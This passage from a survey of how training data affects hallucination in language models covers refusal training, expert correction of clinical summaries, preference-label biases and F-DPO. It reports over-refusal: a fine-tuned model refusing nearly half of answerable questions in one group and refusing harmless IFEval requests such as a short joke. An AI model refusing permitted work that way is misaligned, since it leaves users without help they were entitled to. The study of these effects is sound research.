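|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 47.4% | 2,679 | 97 | 82.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 37.1% | 4,268 | 45 | 78.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 37.9% | 3,680 | 22 | 78.6% |

This is good evidence that unknown claims in ordinary assistant data cause hallucination. Terse training data can't explain the result, because the answers with only known claims were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 for answers with no known claims. As before, though, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the 100% model refusing the harder requests.

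Excluding refusals, the models trained on 0% and 50% known claims were about equally accurate, and only the model trained on 100% known claims was more accurate. Removing some of the unknown claims might therefore do little to improve accuracy if many remain. With only three settings and one base model, it isn't clear where the improvement begins.

More surprisingly, the three models refused 214, 13 and 4 of the biography requests, although each training set contained 302 refusal examples. Such examples seem to teach a model to refuse only if the other examples contain answers it already knows. If some of them give definite answers about facts it lacks, the training data no longer separates the questions it should answer from those it should refuse. This result suggests that SFT teaches models to guess, a question that Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places left open.

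The number of refusal examples also matters. When Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but included 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. Its score without refusals was about 42%, close to UNIT's, and it gave 2,989 supported claims, compared with UNIT's 5,043. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage over the simpler filter on biographies therefore depended on about 200 extra refusals in the training data.

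### Refusing the right questions

Becker and colleagues tested how selectively the models refuse using UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some ask about invented concepts, and others are real questions with nouns replaced by invented words. The published precision and recall imply the following refusal rates.

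| Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable refused, standard | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, standard | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented words in real questions | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model refused more of the unanswerable questions in every group, but it also refused roughly twice as many answerable ones, including nearly half of those in the third group. Becker and colleagues emphasize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and rose in all three groups. Overall accuracy rose in two groups and fell slightly in the false-premise group.

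The model also began refusing requests that need no facts. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in the instruction-following test IFEval, mostly creative writing such as a short joke about a tax official. These refusals account for its lower score on that test. Its average over four general tasks was 68.9, compared with 69.8 for the standard model.

Later training stages can teach a model to abstain about as often without rewriting the SFT answers. The Olmo team published its 7-billion-parameter instruct model after each stage. The SFT version refused 9 of the 500 biographies, the version after DPO refused 200, and the version after reinforcement learning with automatic checks refused 229. Excluding refusals, the three versions scored 33.5%, 43.8% and 49.1%.

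Becker and colleagues' own Olmo model, which had only SFT on Recall Rewrite data, refused 120 and scored 42.9%. It also made fewer supported claims than the final official model (3,730 compared with 4,860). On WildHallucinations it scored 82.5%, while the three official versions scored at most 78.4%. The official models had far more training data of other kinds, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the data from those of the training stages. Nobody has yet shown whether gains from Recall Rewrite would remain after DPO and reinforcement learning.

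### Cost and coverage

Probing is cheap for a small dataset. Becker and colleagues spent $43.98 on GPT-5 mini to process 3,468 examples, about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 mixture would cost about $12,000, far less than a typical contract for human data. The base model must also answer ten questions about every claim, which comes to about 400,000 answers for OASST1 and more than 100 million for Tülu 3 if the answers in that dataset are similar to OASST1's. UNIT doesn't need this step because it uses the base model's probabilities for the existing text.

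The loss of coverage is harder to avoid, though Becker and colleagues could adjust it by changing the thresholds. When they stopped counting contradictions, the number of supported claims on WildHallucinations rose from 6,006 to 6,877, but the share of claims that were supported fell from 82.8% to 80.5%. The stricter setting might be justified for a medical assistant but not for a brainstorming tool.

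The loss would probably be greater with specialist data, because the base model would lack more of the facts and a filter would delete them. A developer could instead supply those facts in documents given with the question or through continued pre-training, and use SFT to teach the model how to answer. Keeping the specialists' original answers would also make sense, because a larger base model may have learned facts that a smaller one has not.

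## Expert correction of examples that must match a source document

When a model must answer from a document, a person can correct its training answers by checking them against that document. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed unsupported statements from 100 training summaries, and the model they trained on the corrected summaries produced 40% fewer hallucinations. But doctors had written the faulty summaries, and later work suggests that doctors' corrections can also make a model less faithful.

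### When the facts are in the prompt

The experiments on unknown facts tested what a model could recall from pre-training. The facts in a summary should come from the document in the prompt, so a training answer needs to match that document rather than the model's memory.

In the earlier metformin example, the doctor who wrote the summary might have learned the diagnosis by talking to the patient. A model trained on that summary doesn't have access to the conversation, so it may learn to fill in missing information with plausible guesses. Gao's argument about imitation also applies here, except that the gap is between what the writer knew and what the prompt contains.

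In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) studied Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which crowd workers answered questions using a passage from Wikipedia. About 71% of the answers contained hallucinations, such as invented personal experiences. Ten trained crowd workers rewrote the answers to match the passages, or to say that a passage didn't contain the answer. In a sample of 500 edited answers, 94% were faithful to the passages.

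Dziri and colleagues then trained T5, an early Google language model, on each version. Human judges found hallucinations in 56% of its responses after training on the original data and in 23% after training on the corrected set, which was a third of the size. Correction mattered more than volume here, and it didn't require subject experts, because a careful reader could check each answer against a short passage.

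### One hundred patient summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues used medical records from a Boston hospital, in which one section describes the patient's stay in technical language and another explains it to the patient. They treated the technical section as the source document and the doctor's explanation as the summary.

Two sixth-year German medical students who were working in a hospital checked 100 of these summaries. They marked statements that were medically wrong, contradicted the source or had no support in it, but allowed general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed. They worked separately and then agreed on a list of 286 hallucinations, nearly three per summary. This took each student about 36 hours. The paper's total of 70 hours per student also includes work on the summaries that models later wrote for the test.

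These statements count as hallucinations because the source section didn't contain the information. Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who may have drawn on other parts of the record or on things that nobody wrote down.

The researchers made a cleaned copy of the training set by removing or replacing the marked statements. They trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples in its prompt. Each version summarized the same 20 new records, and the two students marked the results without being told which model had written them. The table gives averages per summary.

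| Model and examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Medical jargon | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

The two Llama training sets had the same number of examples, the same source documents and the same original authors. Only the corrections differed, so neither data volume nor authorship can explain the improvement. Output length and the number of missing key facts barely changed, so the model did not improve by writing less. The doctors' expertise probably contributed to the problem in the original data, because they knew things about their patients that the source section left out.

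Across the 20 summaries, invented conditions fell from 16 to 7 and invented medications fell from 9 to 1, which accounted for most of the improvement. Medical jargon increased, a drawback in a text for patients.

GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with five cleaned ones. It made 14 hallucinations in total with the original examples, 8 with the cleaned ones and 9 with none. The counts are small, but cleaning seems mainly to have removed harm that the original examples caused. A developer with a strong model should therefore include the untrained model in any comparison.

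The Llama result also rests on only 20 records. The number of hallucinations varied so much between summaries that the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two groups of 20 are treated as independent samples. Chance could produce a difference of that size, although a record-by-record comparison might give a clearer answer. The labels were uncertain too, since both students had independently found only 59% of the hallucinations on their final list for the model-written summaries.

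### Corrections that add new facts

Many clinicians now routinely edit AI-drafted notes before signing them. These edits could serve as free expert training data, but the model's input does not always support them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 notes from one such product and estimated that more than 45% contained at least one unsupported edit. The estimate is rough because it relies on a language model that flagged 57% of the notes and on one researcher who checked 20 notes and judged 80% of the flags correct.

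The real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues simulated some for their training experiments. Three small open models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. In a separate step, GPT-5.5 checked every edit against the patient's earlier notes, and the researchers reversed the unsupported ones. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B.

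| Training data | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Without unsupported edits | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but much less faithful. Reversing the unsupported edits before training kept nearly all of the gain in similarity and removed most of the loss in faithfulness. After this filtered training, the model wrote about twice as much as it had before any training, so brevity can't explain the result. The other two models showed a similar pattern. Training on the clinicians' own summaries, with no simulated edits, also lowered faithfulness for all three models.

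Faithfulness rose steadily as the researchers removed a larger share of the unsupported edits. In Becker and colleagues' experiment with stored knowledge, by contrast, removing half of the unknown claims did little to improve accuracy. Partial cleaning may therefore be more worthwhile when answers must match a document.

Nurse practitioners compared summaries from the trained and untrained models for ten hospital stays. They found the untrained model's summary more faithful in eight cases when the trained model had learned from all the edits, but in only one case when it had learned from the filtered edits. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and real clinicians might edit differently from GPT-5.5. The hospital database may also lack notes that the clinicians had seen, so some edits may only appear unsupported.

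In Hegselmann's study, medical students improved the training set by deleting what the source didn't support, whereas clinicians at work also add what they know. A developer who wants faithful summaries could show correctors only the documents the model will see and ask them not to add facts from anywhere else. If outside facts matter to readers, the developer could put them in the prompt.

### Corrections as preference pairs

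A corrected answer and its faulty original also form a preference pair, one that contains the right answer as well as a label.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used this approach for descriptions of images, where the image serves as the source. Annotators corrected the false parts of 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin, changing 2.65 passages per answer on average. The paper doesn't describe them as experts. The researchers then trained the model with a version of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight. In place of the usual log-probability of an answer, it uses

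score = ( Σ log p over unchanged tokens + γ · Σ log p over corrected tokens ) / N

where γ was 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by N keeps long answers from dominating.

The share of responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5% on 146 test prompts. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 34.8%, refers only to wrongly described objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. About half of the overall fall came from training on an existing set of human-labelled questions about images, which had already lowered the rate to 65.1%. That training did not reduce object errors, so the corrections probably account for the fall in those. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave an overall rate of 57.5%, so the extra weight on corrected words made little difference.

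The model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 human-ranked pairs. However, the ranked pairs came from another project, so the two sets differed in more than the type of label. Adding more corrections reduced hallucination further, so volume still mattered.

Automatic checkers can now produce preference pairs for medical text. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used Hegselmann's data and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already undergone alignment training. The program MedCat marked medical terms in the model's drafts that it could not match to the source. The model then revised each draft, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the revision to the original.

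Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted 29 hallucinations before the DPO training and 15 after it. SFT on summaries written by clinicians raised the count to 57. It also made the summaries more fluent, so a reader might have thought they had improved. Relevance ratings rose after the DPO training, which suggests that the model hadn't avoided errors simply by leaving out important information.

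The result is surprising because MedCat is a poor detector. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on summaries written by models, only about 3% of what it flagged matched a labelled hallucination, and it found only a fifth of the hallucinations. The revision step may have compensated, since the model had instructions to keep any marked text that the source supported.

### Misread sources and automatic correction

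Removing unsupported additions may do little to reduce errors that come from misreading the source. After Seethakantha and colleagues' DPO training, the number of statements that contradicted the source stayed at eight, and in Hegselmann's experiment it rose from three to four. Such errors may be more common outside medicine. *HALoGEN* (2025) attributes 83% of the hallucinations in stronger models' summaries to incorrect processing of the source and 17% to facts from outside it.

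*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. Every detail came from the conversation, but the model confused the two people.

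Huang and colleagues therefore trained on mistakes as well as good examples. GPT-4o checked about 112,000 model-written summaries of news and conversations, and marked unsupported passages in 43% of them. The most effective of their three methods, unlikelihood training, uses the ordinary SFT loss for faithful summaries and a different loss for the marked passages:

loss on faithful summaries = −(1 − ε) · Σ log p(token)

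loss on marked passages = −ε · Σ log(1 − p(token))

The second loss falls as the marked tokens become less probable, and ε sets how much the mistakes count. All three methods gave more faithful summaries than training on the good examples alone. However, one of the three automatic measures used GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training data, so part of that score could reflect agreement with GPT-4o.

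Professionals can check a sample of automatic corrections instead of making every correction themselves. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that replaces invented laws in training answers with the most similar real ones from a database. Three legal practitioners checked the replacements for 100 difficult questions and found that 74% to 84% were right, depending on which model wrote the answers. A wrong replacement could be harder to notice than the original error, because the cited law exists.

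### Model-written examples about a television manual

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, found little benefit from correcting training answers by hand. They built a customer-support assistant that answers questions about a Samsung television from passages in its manual. Their training set had 534 questions written by crowd workers, and Llama 3 8B generated the answers. One of the researchers corrected these answers, and GPT-4o corrected another copy.

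They also had Llama 3 and GPT-4o each write 416 new questions with answers, covering the same parts of the manual, and used GPT-4o to correct both sets. They then trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset. Training a model on its own examples is called self-training, and training it on a stronger model's examples is called distillation.

Three doctoral students in linguistics judged 100 answers from each model. Half of the test questions came from online forums, and the manual often didn't answer them. FActScore here measures how much of an answer the manual supports, and it covers only the other 50 questions.

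| Training data | Examples | FActScore | Answers with hallucinations | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| Crowd questions, manual correction | 534 | 88.1% | 14 | 69 |
| Crowd questions, GPT-4o correction | 534 | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| GPT-4o's questions and answers | 416 | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Llama 3's questions and answers | 416 | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| Llama 3's, plus 100 unanswerable questions | 516 | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

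Self-training did about as well as distillation, and both led to fewer hallucinations than the crowd-sourced data. But a difference between 7 and 14 answers out of 100 could be due to chance. Only the last model gave significantly more good answers than the untrained one, and it was trained on extra examples that taught it to indicate when a passage lacked the answer.

The comparison also doesn't show that models write better answers than people, because a model wrote the answers in every dataset. The crowd workers supplied only questions, which were shorter and more varied than the models' questions. Manual correction barely changed the FActScore, which was 88.0% with the uncorrected answers. One possible reason is that Llama 3 was given the relevant passage when it wrote them, so its answers may have contained fewer unsupported statements to remove than the doctors' summaries did.

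Lewis and colleagues suspected that self-training worked well because a model finds its own wording familiar. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For each passage, they calculated

difference = perplexity of GPT-4o's question and answer − perplexity of Llama 3's question and answer

using the untrained Llama 3 for both. They then built two training sets, each with half of its examples from GPT-4o and half from Llama 3. One set took GPT-4o's examples where the difference was smallest and Llama 3's where it was largest, so that the text was as familiar as possible. The other did the reverse.

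On the crowd workers' questions, the model trained on the familiar set had a FActScore of 91.0%, compared with 88.3% for the other model, a statistically significant difference. Both sets had the same mix of authors and the same correction process, so the result suggests that familiar training text can reduce hallucination even when the facts are in the prompt.

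## Expert, crowd and AI judgements in preference data

Raters who only choose between two answers, without correcting them, can reward a false statement they missed. More labels don't help if most raters miss the same errors. Experiments so far give stronger evidence for careful checking than for expertise itself, partly because few studies measure whether experts' choices are more accurate.

### How a label becomes a reward

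Reward models usually learn their scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(answer 1 chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

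loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

DPO uses the same formula, with β · log(π/π₀) in place of the score.

Suppose that many raters compare a plain, true answer with a fluent, false one, and only 40% choose the true one. The loss is lowest when the formula also gives the true answer a probability of 0.4, so the scores settle at

r(true) − r(false) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

With 100 labels, the estimated difference would usually fall between about −0.8 and 0, so it might not be clear which answer scores higher. With 10,000 labels, it would fall between −0.45 and −0.37, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If each rater picks the true answer 40% of the time, majority voting also makes the labels less accurate, because a majority of three picks the true answer 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

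Random mistakes have a different effect. If a share *p* of raters prefer the true answer, but a share ε of all labels are flipped by accident, the true answer wins

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

of the time. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this is 68%, and the difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The true answer still scores higher, and more labels make that clearer. Volume therefore averages out random error but not a bias that most raters share.

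Later training can magnify a small difference in reward. Under the objective with the KL penalty, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the true answer by e^(difference/β). If a model starts by giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up giving the true one less than 2% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and few datasets have more than five labels for one pair. But a reward model is trained on many similar pairs, and learns from them how much raters value fluency compared with truth.

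### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) studied what raters value by having one group of crowd workers score 900 answers for overall quality and another group mark ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

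The workers also had trouble judging factuality separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Workers rated these answers as less factual, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the prompt.

In a second experiment, the models were given hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The appendix to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

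| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. Crowd workers found errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often as the researchers did. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which probably explains why they had fewer errors, but not why the workers missed so many in the assertive ones.

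Lack of time may explain part of the gap. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and had to check both for every type of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. This could mean that raters reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. The models differed in many other ways, so they treat this as preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness.

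Lambert lists other biases in preference data, including biases towards long answers, flattery and answers that begin well. Judgements also depend on how developers ask for them. According to *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), about 60% of feedback from both human and AI raters can yield contradictory preferences depending on whether they score answers separately or rank them against each other.

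### Whether experts judge better

The researchers' own error counts don't show that specialists resist confident wording, because the researchers had designed the experiment and had no special expertise in the answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A proper test, which still seems to be missing, would show independent specialists the same claims in cautious and assertive wording.

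In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts and crowd workers on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed half the time. For 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs.

This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it may seem. Suppose all four raters came from the same group and each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time. When the two raters in each pair agreed, the pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha also compared the groups' preferences, not their accuracy, so the analysis can't show whether experts were better at noticing false statements.

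Jha then had three open models judge a sample of the same pairs. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. AI judges may have learned the crowd's preferences from their own training data. But the result could also arise if the crowd's labels were more consistent than the experts'.

Accuracy is easier to measure for faithfulness. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better Than Reported?*, took 640 examples from four existing datasets. Each example had a source text, a second text and a label for whether the source supports the second text. The researchers had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 relabel them all. When the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers acted as experts and decided the correct label without seeing either the original or the models' label. The table shows how well different raters agreed.

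| Raters | Examples | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers per example | 400 | 0.07 |
| Two experts, working separately | 222 disputed ones | 0.49 |
| The same experts, after discussion | 222 disputed ones | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with four different prompts | 640 | 0.71 |

The crowd workers barely agreed with each other more than chance would predict, and their majority vote matched the final labels at close to chance level. The AI labels did much better, with an F1 score of 0.83. The experts sided with the models in about 46% of the disputes over original labels, and found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

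These figures make the models look better than they are. The experts reviewed only disputed examples, so the figures leave out any mistake that the models shared with the original label. GPT-4's agreement with itself also measures its consistency rather than its accuracy.

The crowd's poor results may be due more to a lack of training and attention than to a lack of expertise. The annotators for two of the original datasets had practised in two pilot studies, and their agreement was about 0.7. In the new experiment, crowd workers who labelled more examples were usually more accurate, but most labelled only a few. The experts also missed things, and when they changed a label during discussion, it was usually because one had noticed an unsupported statement that the other had overlooked.

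### Small numbers of selected labels

Specialists are expensive, so developers look for ways to use them only where their labels would make the most difference. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports paying experts $250 an hour to judge answers in mathematics and 30 academic subjects, and still having difficulty getting them to agree.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google selected and labelled training data for detecting unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large number of ads, for example as clickbait or harmless. A program then groups similar ads and finds groups that overlap but have different labels. From these groups, it sends experts the ads that are very similar to each other but labelled differently. The process therefore relies on selecting examples as well as on expert labelling. The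 team fine-tunes the model on some of the experts' labels, tests it on the rest and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowd labels. They tested two small Gemini models on two tasks and used kappa to measure each model's agreement with the experts.

| Task | Model size | About 100,000 crowd labels | About 250 to 450 expert labels | Agreement among experts |
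|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

A few hundred expert labels were much better than 100,000 crowd labels for the larger model and about equally good for the smaller one. In these experiments, using expert labels reduced the amount of data by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the article's title refers to larger production systems, for which the article gives no detailed results.

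The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from expertise. The two training sets contained different ads, and about 40% of the expert-labelled ones broke the rules, compared with 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. If crowd workers had also labelled the ads given to the experts, the experiment could have separated the effect of who labelled the ads from the effect of which ads were selected. The crowd's labels clearly differed from the experts', with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. But many of these decisions have no objectively right answer, so the test measured agreement with experts, who had labelled only one of the training sets.

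The result also concerns classification. The models sorted ads into categories and didn't write answers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about hallucination.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied a similar idea to preference pairs. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then calculates, for each pair,

difference = r(answer labelled better) − r(answer labelled worse)

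A large positive difference means the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and the method keeps the pair. If the difference is strongly negative, the label is probably wrong, so the method reverses it. People label some of the pairs just above the threshold for reversal, where the reward model is less confident. A new reward model then learns from the kept pairs and the human labels, with each human label repeated four times, and the process starts again.

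The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs from conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs (about 9,700). On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7% (about 6,500). Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

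They then trained models with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each one with a model that had only had SFT.

| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, Xu and colleagues simulated the human raters in this experiment by looking up existing labels. Many of these seemed to be wrong, so they had first trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR). Some of the "human" labels in the table therefore came from a reward model, which probably made them easier for another reward model to predict. With the original labels, DPO had a win rate of only 51.0% on HH-RLHF.

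RLTHF is good evidence that choosing which pairs to label can save effort, but not evidence about subject experts, since the experiment didn't compare them with other raters. The judging criteria were helpfulness, harmlessness and concision, and the researchers did not measure hallucination separately.

### The same raters with better tools

Some developers now build large preference sets with specialists. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, and work experience in software to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair. They could search the internet but couldn't use language models.

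Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which test whether a reward model prefers the better answer. These scores were about ten points above the previous best results. It is unclear how much the specialists contributed to this gain, because the new dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered more kinds of task.

After filtering, agreement was about 0.89 for both the science specialists and the general annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Such a filter removes careless labels and difficult cases but not a shared bias, because raters who all prefer the same confident, false answer still agree with each other.

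*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a more informative experiment, in which the same annotators judged three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on the type of task and what to look for, and 3.2 points when they followed a full checking procedure. Under this procedure, annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code for programming tasks. They could use help from AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

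The three sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, which may explain the smallest gain but not the largest. Because the people were the same, the largest gain must have come from the procedure. A developer who pays for experts but gives them only two answers to compare and a few minutes may therefore be wasting much of the money.

Liu and colleagues also compared filtering by people with filtering by language models. In the first round of their process, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already judged added 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

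These human judgements then guided automatic filtering on a much larger scale. Of the 40 million pairs in the full collection, 26 million passed. In tests on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the reward model. Training on about 290,000 high-quality pairs, 1.8% of that version, gave most of the benefit and was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding more filtered pairs continued to improve the result.

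The factuality section of the RewardBench 2 test gives some idea of whether these reward models favour true answers. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.6%, compared with 69.9% for the team's earlier model of the same size. Model size also mattered. On the same new data, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 58.2% and one with 8 billion scored 79.8%. A better reward model should make it easier to train an assistant that hallucinates less, but these scores don't measure the assistant's answers.

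### Labelling truth separately from preference

Developers can label truth separately rather than rely on raters to reward it. FLAME does this with an additional set of preference pairs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method that changes the DPO formula itself.

Each answer gets a label *h*, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋,

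Δh = h₋ − h₊

If Δh is −1, the raters preferred a false answer to a true one, and F-DPO swaps the two. After this step, Δh is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual, and 0 when both answers have the same label. Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · (m − λ · Δh) )

As in ordinary DPO, *m* is how much the model has shifted towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since training began. When Δh is 0, the formula is ordinary DPO. When Δh is 1, the model has to shift much further before the loss becomes small. The researchers set λ to 100.

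A pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(−β(m − λΔh)). With β = 0.1, this factor starts at 0.5 for an ordinary pair and falls to 0.12 once *m* reaches 20. For a pair whose answers differ in truth, it starts at almost 1 and is still almost 1 when *m* is 20. Such pairs therefore continue to push the model towards the factual answer long after ordinary pairs have mostly stopped influencing it.

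The training set had 45,000 pairs, built from an earlier Skywork collection. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as factual or not. The researchers also had a language model add plausible errors to correct answers to create more pairs that differ in factuality. The table shows the hallucination rate, which the researchers define as the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

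| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more, as one would expect if preferences sometimes favour fluent but false answers. Every model hallucinated less with F-DPO than with ordinary DPO, although Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more than it had before training.

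For most models, swapping the mislabelled pairs mattered less than adding the λ term. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the λ term alone lowered it to 15.0%. If the researchers applied the formula unchanged in the λ-only test, the term would also have made training almost ignore the mislabelled pairs, because a Δh of −1 makes their loss very small from the start. Nahum and colleagues trained small models to check factual consistency and found that correcting bad labels could work better than discarding them, but only if the AI judge was very confident that the label was wrong.

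The size of the improvement is uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. In a sample, its scores correlated with people's at 0.8, but they reflected more than factual accuracy. In one published example, it gave an answer 1 out of 10 for agreeing to help bypass an agency's encryption, and gave the F-DPO model 9 for refusing. Some of the apparent fall in hallucination may therefore reflect more refusals of harmful requests.

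Results on other tests were mixed. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in choosing the one correct answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval's general prompts, most differences were tiny, but the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO.

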